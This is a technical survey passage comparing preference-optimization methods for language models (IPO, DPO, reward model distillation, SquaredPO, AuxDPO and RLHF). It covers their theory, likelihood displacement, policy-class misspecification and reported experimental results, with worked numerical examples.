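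If Ψ(q) = log(q/(1 − q)) and the Bradley–Terry model holds, the first term is the average reward minus a constant, so the optimal policy is the same as for RLHF and DPO. But log-odds have no upper limit, so raising a preference from 99% to 99.9% increases Ψ slightly more than raising one from 50% to 90%.

Identity preference optimization (IPO) uses Ψ(q) = q instead. The reward of a response becomes its win rate against μ, written w(y), which always lies between 0 and 1. By the same algebra as for RLHF, the optimal policy is

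π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp( w(y)/τ ) / Z.

Azar and colleagues turn this formula into a loss on pairs to avoid estimating every win rate. Let h(y, y′) be the log-ratio log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) minus the same quantity for y′. Z cancels in this difference, so at the optimum h(y, y′) = (w(y) − w(y′))/τ for every pair. A developer could therefore minimize the squared difference between the two sides.

The labels can replace the unknown win rates. Let I be 1 if y won the comparison and 0 if it lost. When both responses are independent draws from μ, minimizing the average of (h(y, y′) − I/τ)² gives the same policy. This works because h is one response's log-ratio minus the other's, so averaging over opponents turns the individual labels into win rates.

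Each recorded comparison counts twice, once with the winner listed first and I = 1, and once with the loser first and I = 0. Adding the two squares and dropping a constant gives the IPO loss:

L_IPO = E[ ( h(y_w, y_l) − 1/(2τ) )² ].

DPO's loss keeps falling as h increases, whereas IPO's loss starts rising once h exceeds 1/(2τ). The table shows the probability of the preferred response when there are only two responses and the reference policy and μ are both uniform.

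| Penalty weight (β or τ) | DPO, 80% of labels agree | DPO, all labels agree | IPO, 80% of labels agree | IPO, all labels agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | above 0.999 | 1 | 0.953 | 0.993 |
| 1 | 0.800 | 1 | 0.574 | 0.622 |
| 10 | 0.535 | 1 | 0.507 | 0.512 |

If the true frequency is 80% and the developer has one label, IPO overshoots it by less than five percentage points at each of these weights, while DPO's predicted probability goes to 1 in every row.

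### What IPO keeps

IPO drops the logistic curve and doesn't assume that people's choices come from scores, but its optimal policy still depends on one number per response. For the labeler with the 90% cycle, a μ that produces a and b 40% of the time each and c 20% gives win rates of 58% for a, 50% for c and 42% for b. Like DPO, IPO raises a more than c, although the labeler prefers c to a.

The logistic curve and the existence of a score are thus separate assumptions. Under the logistic curve, unanimous labels require infinite score differences. IPO removes this problem but still assigns one number to each response, which conflicts with cyclic preferences. Its win rates, which also determine the Borda count, depend on the mix of responses in the data. Nash learning avoids this dependence by measuring win rates against the policy itself instead of a fixed μ.

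Azar and colleagues also report a case with four responses in which IPO favors the one that beats all others, while DPO favors one that wins a single matchup 99% of the time. This result can't come from DPO's exact optimum if all pairs are equally common, because the best Bradley–Terry fit then also ranks responses by win rate, which is 69% for the response that beats all others and 50% for the one DPO favors.

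Fisch and colleagues found that an extra label favoring a response can reduce its lead under IPO. Suppose the data contain one label for C over B and one for B over A. IPO then separates the log-ratios of C and A by 1/τ. Adding a label for C over A reduces this gap to 2/(3τ), although it should increase confidence that C is better. The smaller gap is the correct one for IPO's objective, since the win rates of C and A against a uniform μ are 5/6 and 1/6. The larger gap arises because a dataset that never compares C with A violates the assumption that both responses in a pair are independent draws from μ.

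The bounded target hasn't made IPO clearly better in practice. When Yang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B Instruct with each method, the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 20.4% for IPO and 25.1% for DPO. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) cites a comparison by Li in which none of 20 DPO variants beat the original DPO after correction for the number of tests.

### Fitting DPO to a reward model's scores

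Fisch and colleagues keep DPO's way of training but replace the labels with the scores of an explicit reward model. For any two responses y₁ and y₂, their loss is

( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) − β h(y₁, y₂) )².

They call this reward model distillation. If the reward model scores C only ln 4 higher than A, the loss is smallest when the ratio of C's probability to A's has grown by a factor of 4^(1/β), even if the dataset has a single label. IPO is the special case in which every winner scores 1 and every loser scores 0, with β = 2τ.

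Fisch and colleagues prove that the best policy under this loss is the RLHF optimum for r if the pairs cover all possible responses. The proof doesn't require the Bradley–Terry model, because r can come from any source. The pairs don't need labels either, and the reward model can be larger than the policy. A developer can compute all the scores before training, which avoids the sampling that makes reinforcement learning compute-intensive.

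A bad reward model still leads to a bad policy, so Fisch and colleagues also use several reward models and maximize the policy's improvement under the least favorable one. In practice, they fit the policy to the closest reward model and add a penalty of KL(π_ref ‖ π), which becomes large when the policy almost never gives responses that the reference policy often gives.

To test these methods, they relabeled pairs of Reddit summaries with a reward model that they treated as ground truth. They then selected training sets in which the longer summary was preferred in anywhere from 20% to 80% of pairs. When it was preferred in at most half, all the distillation methods beat both DPO and IPO. The best method usually used an ensemble of five reward models, each trained on data with a different length bias. Building that ensemble required knowing which bias to expect, and an ensemble of checkpoints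 from one training run did not improve results.

On ordinary helpfulness data, the benefit was small. The policy trained with the ensemble beat the DPO policy in 49.7% of comparisons and lost in 46.9%, with the rest tied. A policy trained with a single reward model won 48.2% of its comparisons and lost the same share. An explicit reward model therefore helped most when the preference data were skewed.

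### When the preferred response becomes less likely

The fall in both responses' probabilities that Lambert describes also occurs on held-out test data, according to *DPO-Shift* (2025). In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement. They describe it as harmless when the lost probability goes to similar answers and catastrophic when it goes to answers with the opposite meaning.

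They found both kinds in experiments with a single prompt and one-token answers. When they trained Llama 3 8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, and variants such as "yes" became more likely. When they trained OLMo 1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens whose probability rose most.

The cause is how a language model computes probabilities. Each token has a vector, and the model takes the inner product of that vector with a hidden vector for the context. The result is the token's logit, which determines its probability. A DPO step moves the hidden vector in the direction of the winner's vector minus the loser's. If the two vectors are similar, the subtraction removes most of what they have in common.

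Suppose "No" has the vector (1, 3), "Never" has (0, 4) and "Yes" has (1, −3). Subtracting the vector for "Never" from the vector for "No" gives (1, −1). Adding this to the hidden vector lowers the logit of "No" by 2 and that of "Never" by 4, but raises that of "Yes" by 4. The margin between "No" and "Never" grows, as intended, but the model also shifts toward "Yes".

When Razin and colleagues used DPO to train Llama 3 8B Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the pairs whose responses had the most similar hidden vectors prevented the drop. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) notes that several studies also found worse performance on mathematics and reasoning, where few responses are correct, so lost probability is likely to go to wrong ones.

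Neither the logistic curve nor the existence of a score explains this behavior. Razin and colleagues also observed it with IPO, and their analysis covers any loss that depends only on the margin between two log-probabilities.

An explicit reward model also learns only differences between scores, but its scores aren't probabilities, so a drop in both scores has no effect on the policy. During reinforcement learning, the policy generates its own responses, so if it starts to answer "Yes", the reward model scores that answer and training can correct it, provided the score is right.

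*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem to the penalty. It proves that DPO's loss also follows from a version of the RLHF objective that penalizes changes only to responses in the dataset. Let t be the ratio of a response's new probability to its old one. The KL penalty adds t log t for each response, weighted by its old probability, and this term is lowest at t = 1/e ≈ 0.37. If some response outside the dataset has a reward at least as high as every response in it, the optimal policy for this version cuts the probability of each response in the dataset to about 37% of its old value or less. The full penalty also counts the responses that gain probability, which removes the incentive to make these cuts.

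Their alternative, SquaredPO, replaces t log t with (log t)²/2, which is lowest when the probability stays the same. They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on Reddit summaries for four passes through the data and compared each result with the original model.

| Epochs | DPO's win rate | SquaredPO's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 50.8% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 51.0% |

With DPO, 99.63% of the winning responses that lost probability in the first epoch kept losing it in each of the next three, compared with 4.21% with SquaredPO. But SquaredPO's win rates are all close to 50%, so it prevented damage without improving the summaries much.

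Guo, Li and Chen (2025) repair the loss differently in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*. They show that DPO's loss has the same gradient as the sum of a term that uses the labels and a regularizer that doesn't. Developers normally compute both on the labeled pairs alone, but the regularizer could cover every possible response. To make this computationally feasible, they treat all unlabeled responses as a single response whose probability is 1 minus the total probability of the labeled ones. The loss then determines the level of each labeled response's probability as well as the gaps between those probabilities.

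A simpler remedy is to add an ordinary fine-tuning loss on the winning responses. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* reports that with this loss, the winners' implicit rewards stayed between −0.07 and 0.05, while the losers' fell to −14.2. Razin and colleagues found that adding the loss preserved refusals less well than filtering out pairs whose two responses were similar.

### Whether equivalence depends on the reference policy

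Yang and colleagues formalize their objection to DPO's derivation in a theorem that DPO and RLHF optimize the same objective if and only if the RLHF-optimal policy makes every preferred response more likely than the rejected one. For a pair with a true score difference Δr, this requires the reference policy's log-ratio, log(π_ref(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)), to exceed −Δr/β.

A numerical example shows that this condition isn't the relevant one. It sets β = 1 and Δr = 1 and compares a reference log-ratio of −3, which violates the condition, with one of 3, which satisfies it. The other rows show each method's target log-ratio.

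| | Reference log-ratio −3 | Reference log-ratio 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues' condition | fails | holds |
| RLHF optimum | −2 | 4 |
| DPO optimum, labels in Bradley–Terry proportions | −2 | 4 |
| DPO optimum, only the preferred response ever recorded as winner | none (grows without limit) | none (grows without limit) |

If the labels follow Bradley–Terry proportions, with the better response winning 73% of them, DPO's loss is smallest when the log-ratio has risen by exactly 1. If the better response wins every label, the loss keeps falling as the log-ratio rises. Both results hold whatever the log-ratio's starting point.

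The proof depends on changing the data halfway through. To show that the condition is sufficient, Yang and colleagues treat the RLHF optimum as the best fit to the labels, which requires the labels to follow Bradley–Terry proportions. To show that it is necessary, they raise the winner's log-ratio above the RLHF optimum and find that the loss falls. That calculation counts only labels for the winner, and it would give the same result for a pair that satisfies the condition.

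Elsewhere in their appendix, Yang and colleagues derive the same optimal log-ratio for DPO as for RLHF without using the condition. Azar and colleagues prove a more accurate criterion, which is that DPO and RLHF with an unrestricted policy have the same optimum whenever some finite set of scores minimizes the Bradley–Terry loss. Unanimous labels violate this criterion, but a poor reference policy doesn't.

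The practical warning still holds, but it also applies to RLHF's optimum. DPO's loss curve doesn't show whether a policy still gives the worse response a higher probability. Yang and colleagues argue that RLHF at least makes the trade-off explicit. In the example, lowering β from 1 to 0.25 would move the optimum for both methods from −2 to 1.

Yang and colleagues report that 45.5% of the preference pairs for Llama 3 8B Instruct violate their condition at β = 0.1. The reference log-ratios have a standard deviation of about 47, while the average correction from the reward is only 0.2. The large log-ratios probably reflect length and wording more than quality, since each extra token lowers the probability of a complete response. The violation rate therefore doesn't mean that the model has bad judgment on nearly half of the pairs.

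Their remedy, constrained preference optimization (CPO), adds a reward for making the winner more probable than the loser. Its loss is DPO's with a margin subtracted inside the logistic function:

γ ( 1/π_ref(y_w|x) + 1/π_ref(y_l|x) ).

If implemented as written, this margin would be enormous for text. At their setting of γ = 0.25, a 200-token response with an average probability of one half per token would contribute more than 10^59. Every pair would then have full weight throughout training, as in the unweighted loss that Rafailov and colleagues found could make a model degenerate. A working implementation therefore has to rescale the margin.

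CPO did better than DPO in the reported results, especially with bad reference policies. Yang and colleagues made these policies by fine-tuning the model on the losing responses from 20%, 30% or 40% of the data. With them, DPO reached length-corrected win rates of 15% to 17%, and CPO reached 24% to 28%. This is evidence that DPO depends on a good reference policy. The experiment didn't include RLHF, so it doesn't show whether an explicit reward model would have done better.

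## When the policy class cannot express the score

The derivation of DPO lets the policy be any distribution over responses, but a real network can express only the distributions it can reach by changing its parameters, which make up its policy class. To isolate the effect of this limit, we can suppose that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly for some true score, and that the developer has unlimited labels for every pair. This rules out cycles, disagreement between labelers and unanimous labels as causes, so if DPO and RLHF still return different policies, the difference comes from what their networks can express.

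### When both methods give the same policy

Let π_D be the policy that DPO returns, and let r_D = β log(π_D/π_ref) be its implicit reward. If a developer used r_D as the reward in the second stage of RLHF, the objective for any policy π would be

E_π[ r_D ] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) = −β KL(π ‖ π_D).

The right side reaches its maximum of zero when π equals π_D, so for every policy class, perfect reinforcement learning on DPO's own implicit reward leaves the policy unchanged. With exact optimization, RLHF can therefore return a different policy only if its reward model learns a different score.

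Swamy and colleagues prove two theorems about when this can't happen. Their Theorem 2.2 has four premises:

- Both methods fit the same preference data.
- The explicit reward model can express exactly the scores that the policy class defines, where a policy's score for a response is its log-probability.
- Both methods solve their optimization problems exactly.
- There is no reference policy. The second stage rewards the policy's entropy, a measure of its randomness, instead of penalizing its divergence from a reference.

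Under these premises, both methods return the same policy no matter how few pairs the data contain, even if the policy class cannot express the true score.

Theorem 2.3 adds a reference policy, with β = 1. It also assumes that the policy class contains both the policy that minimizes the DPO loss among all distributions and the one that minimizes the same loss without the reference terms. This is a realizability assumption, meaning that the network can express its target exactly. The theorem needs it because the reward model still expresses scores of the form log π, while DPO's scores are log π − log π_ref. The ideal RLHF policy is then π_ref multiplied by another policy and rescaled, and a network that can express each factor may be unable to express their product.

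*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) avoids this premise by letting the reward model express exactly the scores β log(π/π_ref) for policies π in the class. Both methods then fit the same set of scores to the same data and find the same best fit, so the second stage of RLHF returns DPO's policy by the identity above. If neither network can express its target, both methods end up with the same error.

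Real reward models don't exactly satisfy either version of the premise, because nothing forces their output to be the log-probability of a policy in the class. When Swamy and colleagues trained both kinds of model from the same checkpoint on the same data, the explicit reward model still led to better policies. They attribute the difference to how easily each network learns its score, so limited expressiveness is only one possible reason for such a gap.

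### DPO as a projection

Pukdee and colleagues showed that the Bradley–Terry loss averages the KL divergences between people's actual choice probabilities and those that the scores imply. Gopalan and colleagues use the same fact to describe what DPO does when the policy class can't express the true score r*. For one prompt, DPO returns the policy whose implicit reward r minimizes

Σ n(y, y′) · KL( σ(r*(y) − r*(y′)) ‖ σ(r(y) − r(y′)) ),

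where the sum runs over pairs of responses and n(y, y′) is the number of times people compared y with y′.

DPO projects r* onto the set of scores that the policy class can express, which means it fits the expressible score closest to r*. The comparison counts determine how closeness is measured, and they matter only if the fit is misspecified, meaning that the class can't express r*.

The second stage of RLHF is also a projection, but it uses a different distance. Maximizing reward minus the KL penalty within a class selects the policy with the smallest KL(π ‖ π*), where π* is the optimum over all distributions. Swamy and colleagues prove this for the general case, and it follows from the algebra that produced π*. This distance depends on the responses the policy would generate, not on the comparison counts, which matter to RLHF only if the reward model is misspecified.

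### Three responses and one parameter

Gopalan and colleagues construct a small example in which DPO makes the policy worse. A prompt has three responses with true scores 2, 3 and 1, so the second is the best. The policy has one parameter θ and gives the responses probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. It starts at θ = 0, where each response has probability 1/3, and this uniform policy is also the reference.

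At β = 1, the implicit rewards of responses 1, 2 and 3 are θ, −θ and 0, up to a shared constant. The true scores, shifted so that response 3 has zero, are 1, 2 and 0. Matching the true gap between responses 1 and 3 requires θ = 1, matching the gap between 2 and 3 requires θ = −2, and matching the gap between 1 and 2 requires θ = −0.5. No single θ fits all three pairs, so the fitted θ depends on which pairs the developer collected.

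| Method and data | θ | Probabilities of responses 1, 2, 3 | Expected reward | Reward minus KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| DPO, almost all comparisons between 1 and 3 | 1 | 0.665, 0.090, 0.245 | 1.85 | 1.58 |
| DPO, almost all comparisons between 1 and 2 | −0.5 | 0.186, 0.506, 0.307 | 2.20 | 2.12 |
| DPO, almost all comparisons between 2 and 3 | −2 | 0.016, 0.867, 0.117 | 2.75 | 2.09 |
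| DPO, all pairs equally common | −0.43 | 0.205, 0.481, 0.314 | 2.17 | 2.11 |
| RLHF with the true reward | −0.995 | 0.091, 0.664, 0.245 | 2.42 | 2.15 |

If comparisons of responses 1 and 3 vastly outnumber the rest, DPO moves θ to about 1. People prefer response 1 to response 3, and this policy can fit that preference only by raising θ, which also takes probability away from response 2. The probability of response 2, the best response, falls from 0.333 to 0.090, and the expected reward falls below its starting value. The labels are unlimited and follow the true score, the reference policy covers every response, and the optimization is exact, so the drop is not caused by problems with the data, coverage or optimization.

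RLHF with the true reward moves θ in the opposite direction. No policy in the class favors both responses 1 and 2 over response 3, so RLHF gives response 2 a high probability even though this wrongly puts response 3 above response 1. With a correct reward, RLHF also can't reduce the expected reward. Leaving the policy unchanged incurs no penalty, so any policy that does better on the full objective must have at least the original expected reward.

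RLHF has the advantage here because its reward model can give each response its own score. It recovers the gaps between the scores 2, 3 and 1 from any of these datasets, as long as the dataset contains some comparisons of every pair. If the reward model could express only scores of the form c, −c and 0, it would learn c = 1 from the first dataset, and RLHF would return the same bad policy as DPO.

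The failure also requires very unbalanced data. DPO moves in the wrong direction only if comparisons of responses 1 and 3 are more than about 3.6 times as common as comparisons of each of the other pairs. If the developer samples both responses from the reference policy, as Rafailov and colleagues recommend, all pairs are equally common because that policy is uniform here, and DPO improves the policy.

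Shi and colleagues compare the gradients of RLHF and DPO, which helps explain why the source of the pairs matters. Both methods change the policy according to how far its implicit rewards are from the true scores. RLHF averages over pairs from the current policy and uses the gaps between scores, while DPO averages over dataset pairs and uses the choice probabilities those gaps produce. At the start of training, the current policy is the reference policy. If the dataset also comes from the reference policy and the true gaps are small, the choice probabilities are nearly proportional to the gaps, and both methods start in almost the same direction. If the dataset comes from another model, the starting directions may differ even when the gaps are small.

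### AuxDPO

Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, a variant of DPO that tries to reach the RLHF solution without training a reward model. It uses the fact that a restricted policy can't respond to every difference between rewards. Near the uniform policy in the example, a small increase in θ moves probability from response 2 to response 1 and leaves response 3 almost unchanged. Whether that helps depends only on the gap between the scores of responses 1 and 2, so adding the same number to both doesn't affect what RLHF does.

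AuxDPO adds an auxiliary number δ(x, y) to the implicit reward of each response and fits these numbers together with the policy. It allows only adjustments that RLHF would ignore near the reference policy. Formally, the average of

δ(x, y) ∇ log π_ref(y|x)

over prompts and over responses from the reference policy must be zero.

In the example, this condition gives responses 1 and 2 the same δ, called d, and lets δ be zero for response 3. The scores become θ + d, −θ + d and 0. Setting θ = −0.5 and d = 1.5 gives 1, 2 and 0, which matches every preference exactly, so the comparison counts no longer matter. The policy moves in the right direction, but only about half as far as under RLHF, where θ is −0.995, because AuxDPO relies on an approximation that holds near the reference policy. At β = 10, both policies stay closer to the reference, and AuxDPO's θ of −0.050 nearly matches RLHF's −0.053.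 The proof that AuxDPO finds the RLHF solution covers only large β.

AuxDPO has two auxiliary numbers for each pair in the dataset, while the condition on δ consists of one equation for each parameter of the network. A language model with billions of parameters therefore has far more equations than auxiliary numbers, and in general only δ = 0 satisfies them all, which reduces AuxDPO to ordinary DPO. For large models, Gopalan and colleagues replace the condition with a penalty on each training batch and add a step that keeps the auxiliary numbers from all shrinking to zero. Their experiments therefore test a looser method than the one in their proof.

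That method did well. The experiments measured how often fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B correctly answered questions on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering subjects from law to chemistry. One version was trained on pairs of right and wrong answers from the same benchmark, and another on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset.

| Method | Accuracy after training on MMLU-Pro pairs | Accuracy after training on UltraFeedback |
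|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 25.4% | 25.4% |
| DPO | 46.6% | 27.1% |
| IPO | 47.2% | 31.7% |
| AuxDPO | 52.0% | 39.3% |

DPO on UltraFeedback lowered accuracy in some subjects, including history, where it fell from 38.1% to 32.6%. AuxDPO raised it to 47.4%.

In a separate test, Gopalan and colleagues measured how often three models gave the correct or preferred response a higher probability than the alternative. AuxDPO improved on DPO for every model, benchmark and training set. IPO did better than AuxDPO for Llama 3.2 1B trained on UltraFeedback and tested on MMLU-Pro.

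If misspecification causes DPO's errors, AuxDPO should help most when the policy class is small. Gopalan and colleagues tested this by freezing parts of the network and found a large advantage when only the last layer or a small adapter could change. But the auxiliary numbers could also help because they can account for a mislabeled pair without any change to the policy, which would make training less sensitive to noise. None of the language-model experiments included RLHF, so they don't show whether AuxDPO comes closer to the RLHF solution than DPO does.

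### Which network is too weak

In the three-response example, RLHF has a perfect reward model and DPO has a restricted policy. Shi and colleagues also consider the reverse. They assume exact optimization and unlimited pairs from the reference policy, and they judge each policy by its expected true reward minus the KL penalty.

| Reward model can express the true score | Policy class contains the optimal policy | Result |
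|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Both methods find the optimal policy |
| Yes | No | RLHF is at least as good as DPO |
| No | Yes | DPO is at least as good as RLHF |
| No | No | Equal if both express the same scores; otherwise either can win |

If the reward model can express the true score, RLHF learns that score and then finds the best policy in the class, so DPO can't do better with the same class. If the policy class contains the optimal policy, DPO finds it directly, while RLHF may optimize the wrong reward.

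In the same small policy class, there can be a real gap in either direction. Let the true scores be 1, 1 and 0, with β = 0.1. Responses 1 and 2 are equally good, so the labels comparing them push θ toward zero, and the labels comparing each with response 3 pull equally in both directions. DPO therefore returns the uniform policy, which gives the bad response a probability of 1/3 and has a value of 0.67 after the penalty. RLHF with the true reward puts nearly all the probability on one of the good responses, which raises the value to 0.89. If β is at least 1/3, RLHF loses this advantage because the penalty keeps it at the uniform policy too.

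If the policy can instead be any distribution, but the reward model can only assign scores of the form c, −c and 0, plus a shared constant, the reward model learns c = 0. RLHF then has nothing to optimize and returns the reference policy, which has a value of 0.67. DPO finds the optimal policy, which splits almost all the probability equally between the two good responses and has a value of 0.96.

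Shi and colleagues prove by example that either method can win when the policy and the reward model are both too weak, in different ways. Some of the examples are artificial. In one, the reward model can express only one scoring function, which wrongly ranks one good response above the other. RLHF still beats DPO by 0.73 to 0.67, because following this function happens to make the bad response less likely. In another, RLHF uses a more flexible reward model and DPO wins, but by only about 0.000005. The examples show that neither method is always better, but not how often each would win in practice.

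Collecting new pairs during training changes how often each pair appears, which can change the projection, but it doesn't enlarge the policy class. Shi and colleagues limit θ to between −2 and 2 and set β = 1. With scores of 12, 12 and 0, DPO stays at the uniform policy even when it samples pairs by a scheme designed to imitate RLHF's objective. With scores of 24, 12 and 0 and a reward model restricted in the same way as the policy, RLHF and ordinary DPO both stop at θ ≈ 0.76. Sampling from the current policy moves DPO to the limit of θ = 2, which raises the value from 15.6 to 20.3.

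### Why the policy has the harder target

Shi and colleagues argue that a policy is more likely than a reward model of the same size to be too weak to express the score. A reward model only has to score a finished response, but a policy has to choose the first token, so it must reflect how good the possible continuations are and how likely the reference policy is to produce each one.

Suppose a response with a good ending scores ln 4, one with a bad ending scores 0, and β = 1. The reference policy reaches a good ending 50% of the time after the opening word "Because" and 10% of the time after "Perhaps". The optimal policy multiplies the probability of each opening by the average of exp(r/β) over its continuations. That average is 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 1 = 2.5 for "Because" and 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.3 for "Perhaps". The policy therefore has to nearly double the reference policy's odds of "Because"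 over "Perhaps", although neither word affects the score by itself. It needs a similar adjustment at every later token.

RLHF has the same difficulty, because it must eventually fit a policy to the same target. But if its reward model is accurate, RLHF can search for the best policy within the policy class, whereas DPO has to use the policy's probabilities as the scores.

In practice, the reward model may still be the weaker network. Shi and colleagues point out that InstructGPT used a 6-billion-parameter reward model to train a 175-billion-parameter policy. But a smaller network can express a simple score, so size alone isn't enough to tell which case applies.

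### Experiments with GPT-2

Shi and colleagues tested the cases with GPT-2 Large, fine-tuned on 5,000 question-and-answer examples from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset about safe and unsafe answers. They used an existing model that scores harmlessness as the true reward. They compared RLHF with an online version of DPO, which samples new pairs as it trains, and repeated each run with three random seeds.

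The strong reward model for RLHF was the true reward itself. The weak one was made by training only the last block and output layer of the fine-tuned model on the dataset's safety labels. All of a strong policy's parameters were trainable, while a weak policy had the first half of its blocks frozen.

| Reward model | Policy | Better method |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Strong | RLHF, clearly so when the reward had a larger scale |
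| Strong | Weak | RLHF |
| Weak | Strong | DPO |
| Weak | Weak | DPO |

The two middle rows agree with the theory. The last row is compatible with it, since either method can do better when both networks are weak. In the first row, the two methods' ideal results should be equal, and Shi and colleagues attribute the gap between the observed results to training. They show that online DPO's objective approximates RLHF's well when the implicit rewards are close to the true scores, but the possible error grows with the scale of the reward.

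The strength of the reward model alone predicts the winner in all four rows. Weakening the policy never changed which method did better, so the experiment gives little evidence that a restricted policy hurts DPO more than RLHF. The methods also had different information. When the reward model was strong, RLHF used the exact true score of every response, while DPO learned only from comparisons. When the reward model was weak, RLHF relied on its imperfect scores, but online DPO, as Shi and colleagues define it, gets labels for its new pairs from the true preferences. A fairer test would give both methods the same labels and vary only the capacity of the networks.

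### What the error bounds add

An earlier paper, *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2024), favored DPO when the reward model is too weak. It studied rewards that are a weighted sum of fixed features and policies whose log-probabilities have the same form, apart from normalization. It measured how far each method's expected true reward falls short of the maximum, without subtracting the KL penalty.

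Let ε be the largest error of the best reward that the reward model can express. The bound for RLHF then includes an extra 2ε, which no amount of data removes. For DPO, the extra term is at most 2ε, but it can also be proportional to

β KL(π_θ* ‖ π*),

where π_θ* is the best policy in the class and π* is the best policy of all under the KL penalty. Nika and colleagues conclude that DPO can shrink this term by lowering β as the dataset grows. It can't lower β too quickly, because DPO's error from limited data is proportional to 1/(βn) for n comparisons. Making β proportional to 1/√n balances the two.

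This works only if the divergence stays bounded as β falls, which it doesn't when the policy class can't come close to the best response. Suppose the true scores in the three-response example were 2, 1 and 3. The policy never gives response 3 a probability above 1/3, so its expected reward can't exceed about 2.15, whatever β is. As β falls, π* concentrates on response 3 and the divergence grows in proportion to 1/β, which cancels the benefit of lowering β. Nika and colleagues assume that the policy class contains π*, which makes the extra term zero. Their result then agrees with Shi and colleagues' finding that DPO has the advantage when only the reward model is too weak. Nika and colleagues' analysis doesn't cover the opposite case, in which the reward model is adequate and the policy is not.

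The statistical theory of Wills and colleagues also bounds how much a network's limited capacity adds to DPO's loss. When preferences follow a true score and labels are unlimited, it adds at most one eighth of the network's average squared error in the score differences.

The bound shrinks toward zero as the network grows, but the guaranteed rate is extremely slow for inputs as complex as text. If 1,000 numbers describe a prompt and a response, halving the bound requires the product of the network's depth and width to grow by a factor of roughly 2^250, even for a fairly smooth score. The policy in the theory also has an easier task than a language model, which has to produce its probabilities token by token. In the theory, the network scores a complete response, as an explicit reward model does, and the policy then reweights the reference by the exponential of that score and normalizes over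 all responses.

It is therefore still unclear how much limited capacity matters for real models. Gopalan and colleagues emphasize that a network has far fewer parameters than there are possible responses, while Yang and colleagues expect the resulting error to be small for networks with many more parameters than their data require. Both can be right, because a large network may fit every pair in its dataset yet be unable to express the correct probabilities for all the responses that nobody compared.

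Wills and colleagues also turn their bounds into a guarantee about how often the policy raises the probability of the preferred response relative to its rival. They caution that this doesn't guarantee better responses. In the example with scores 2, 3 and 1, suppose that 1% of the responses in the dataset are response 2, and the rest are split evenly between responses 1 and 3. About 96% of the comparisons between different responses are then between 1 and 3. DPO moves θ to 0.83 and shifts probability in the preferred direction for all of those pairs, but the probability of response 2, the best one, falls from 0.333 to 0.117, and the expected reward drops from 2 to 1.85.

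## How each kind of score carries over to new responses

Labels are limited, so most responses a model could give have never been compared. Two networks can fit the same labeled pairs equally well and still rank new responses differently. Explicit reward models and DPO both assume a single scoring function and use the same loss, so that assumption can't explain such a difference between them. They differ in how they get a score from the network.

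An explicit reward model takes the network's hidden vector for the complete response, called the hidden representation h(x, y), and computes its inner product with a single trained vector u:

r(x, y) = u · h(x, y).

The implicit reward is the sum of the log-ratios of the individual tokens. Each token's probability depends on that token's output vector and the hidden representation of the text before it, so the implicit reward depends on the exact tokens of the response.

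### What the token probabilities have to encode

In the earlier example with β = 1, a good ending scores ln 4 and a bad one scores 0. The reference policy reaches a good ending 50% of the time after "Because" and 10% of the time after "Perhaps", so the optimal policy favors "Because".

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, derive the general rule. Let s be the text so far, t the next token and s′ the text with that token added. For the optimal policy,

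β log( π\*(t|s) / π_ref(t|s) ) = r(s, t) + V(s′) − V(s),

where r(s, t) is any reward that the token earns directly, and V is the value of an unfinished response. If the whole reward comes at the end, the value is

V(s) = β log E[ exp(r/β) ],

averaged over the ways in which the reference policy would continue. The value of a finished response is zero. After "Because", V is ln 2.5 ≈ 0.92, which is higher than the plain average score of 0.69, because the optimal policy will itself choose good endings more often than the reference does.

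If the reference policy uses each opening half the time, the value before the first word is ln 1.9, and the log-ratios are as follows.

| Response | Log-ratio of the opening | Log-ratio of the ending | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Because", good ending | 0.274 | 0.470 | 0.744 |
| "Because", bad ending | 0.274 | −0.916 | −0.642 |
| "Perhaps", good ending | −0.380 | 1.124 | 0.744 |
| "Perhaps", bad ending | −0.380 | −0.262 | −0.642 |

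Each total is the true score minus ln 1.9, whichever opening the response has. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) explains that the values of the intermediate texts cancel in the sum over a response, leaving only a term that depends on the prompt. A perfectly fitted implicit reward therefore ranks complete responses just as the true score does.

The cancellation works only if the network gets every value right. Suppose it has learned the correct probabilities for the endings but still uses the reference probabilities for the openings. The good ending then scores 0.470 after "Because" and 1.124 after "Perhaps". According to these scores, people would choose the "Perhaps" version 66% of the time, although the two are equally good. An explicit reward model can avoid this mistake by learning only to tell good endings from bad ones.

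DPO gives every token in a response the same weight in its gradient, but the log-ratios it learns can differ from token to token, so they can indicate which part of a response made it better or worse. Rafailov and colleagues describe this as a form of credit assignment.

Swamy and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a maze. To learn a score, a network needs some examples in which a route that reaches the exit without crossing a wall beats other routes. Learning the optimal policy requires enough examples to determine the best direction at every square. In principle, each can be computed from the other, but getting the score from the policy only takes a logarithm, whereas getting the policy from the score requires solving the maze.

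### How much data a simple score needs

Shi and colleagues construct a task in which learning the values requires more data. Each response has two tokens, each described by d numerical features. Only k of the first token's features contribute directly to the score, where k is much smaller than d, so this part of the reward is sparse. The first token also affects how good the second one is likely to be, and this effect involves all d features.

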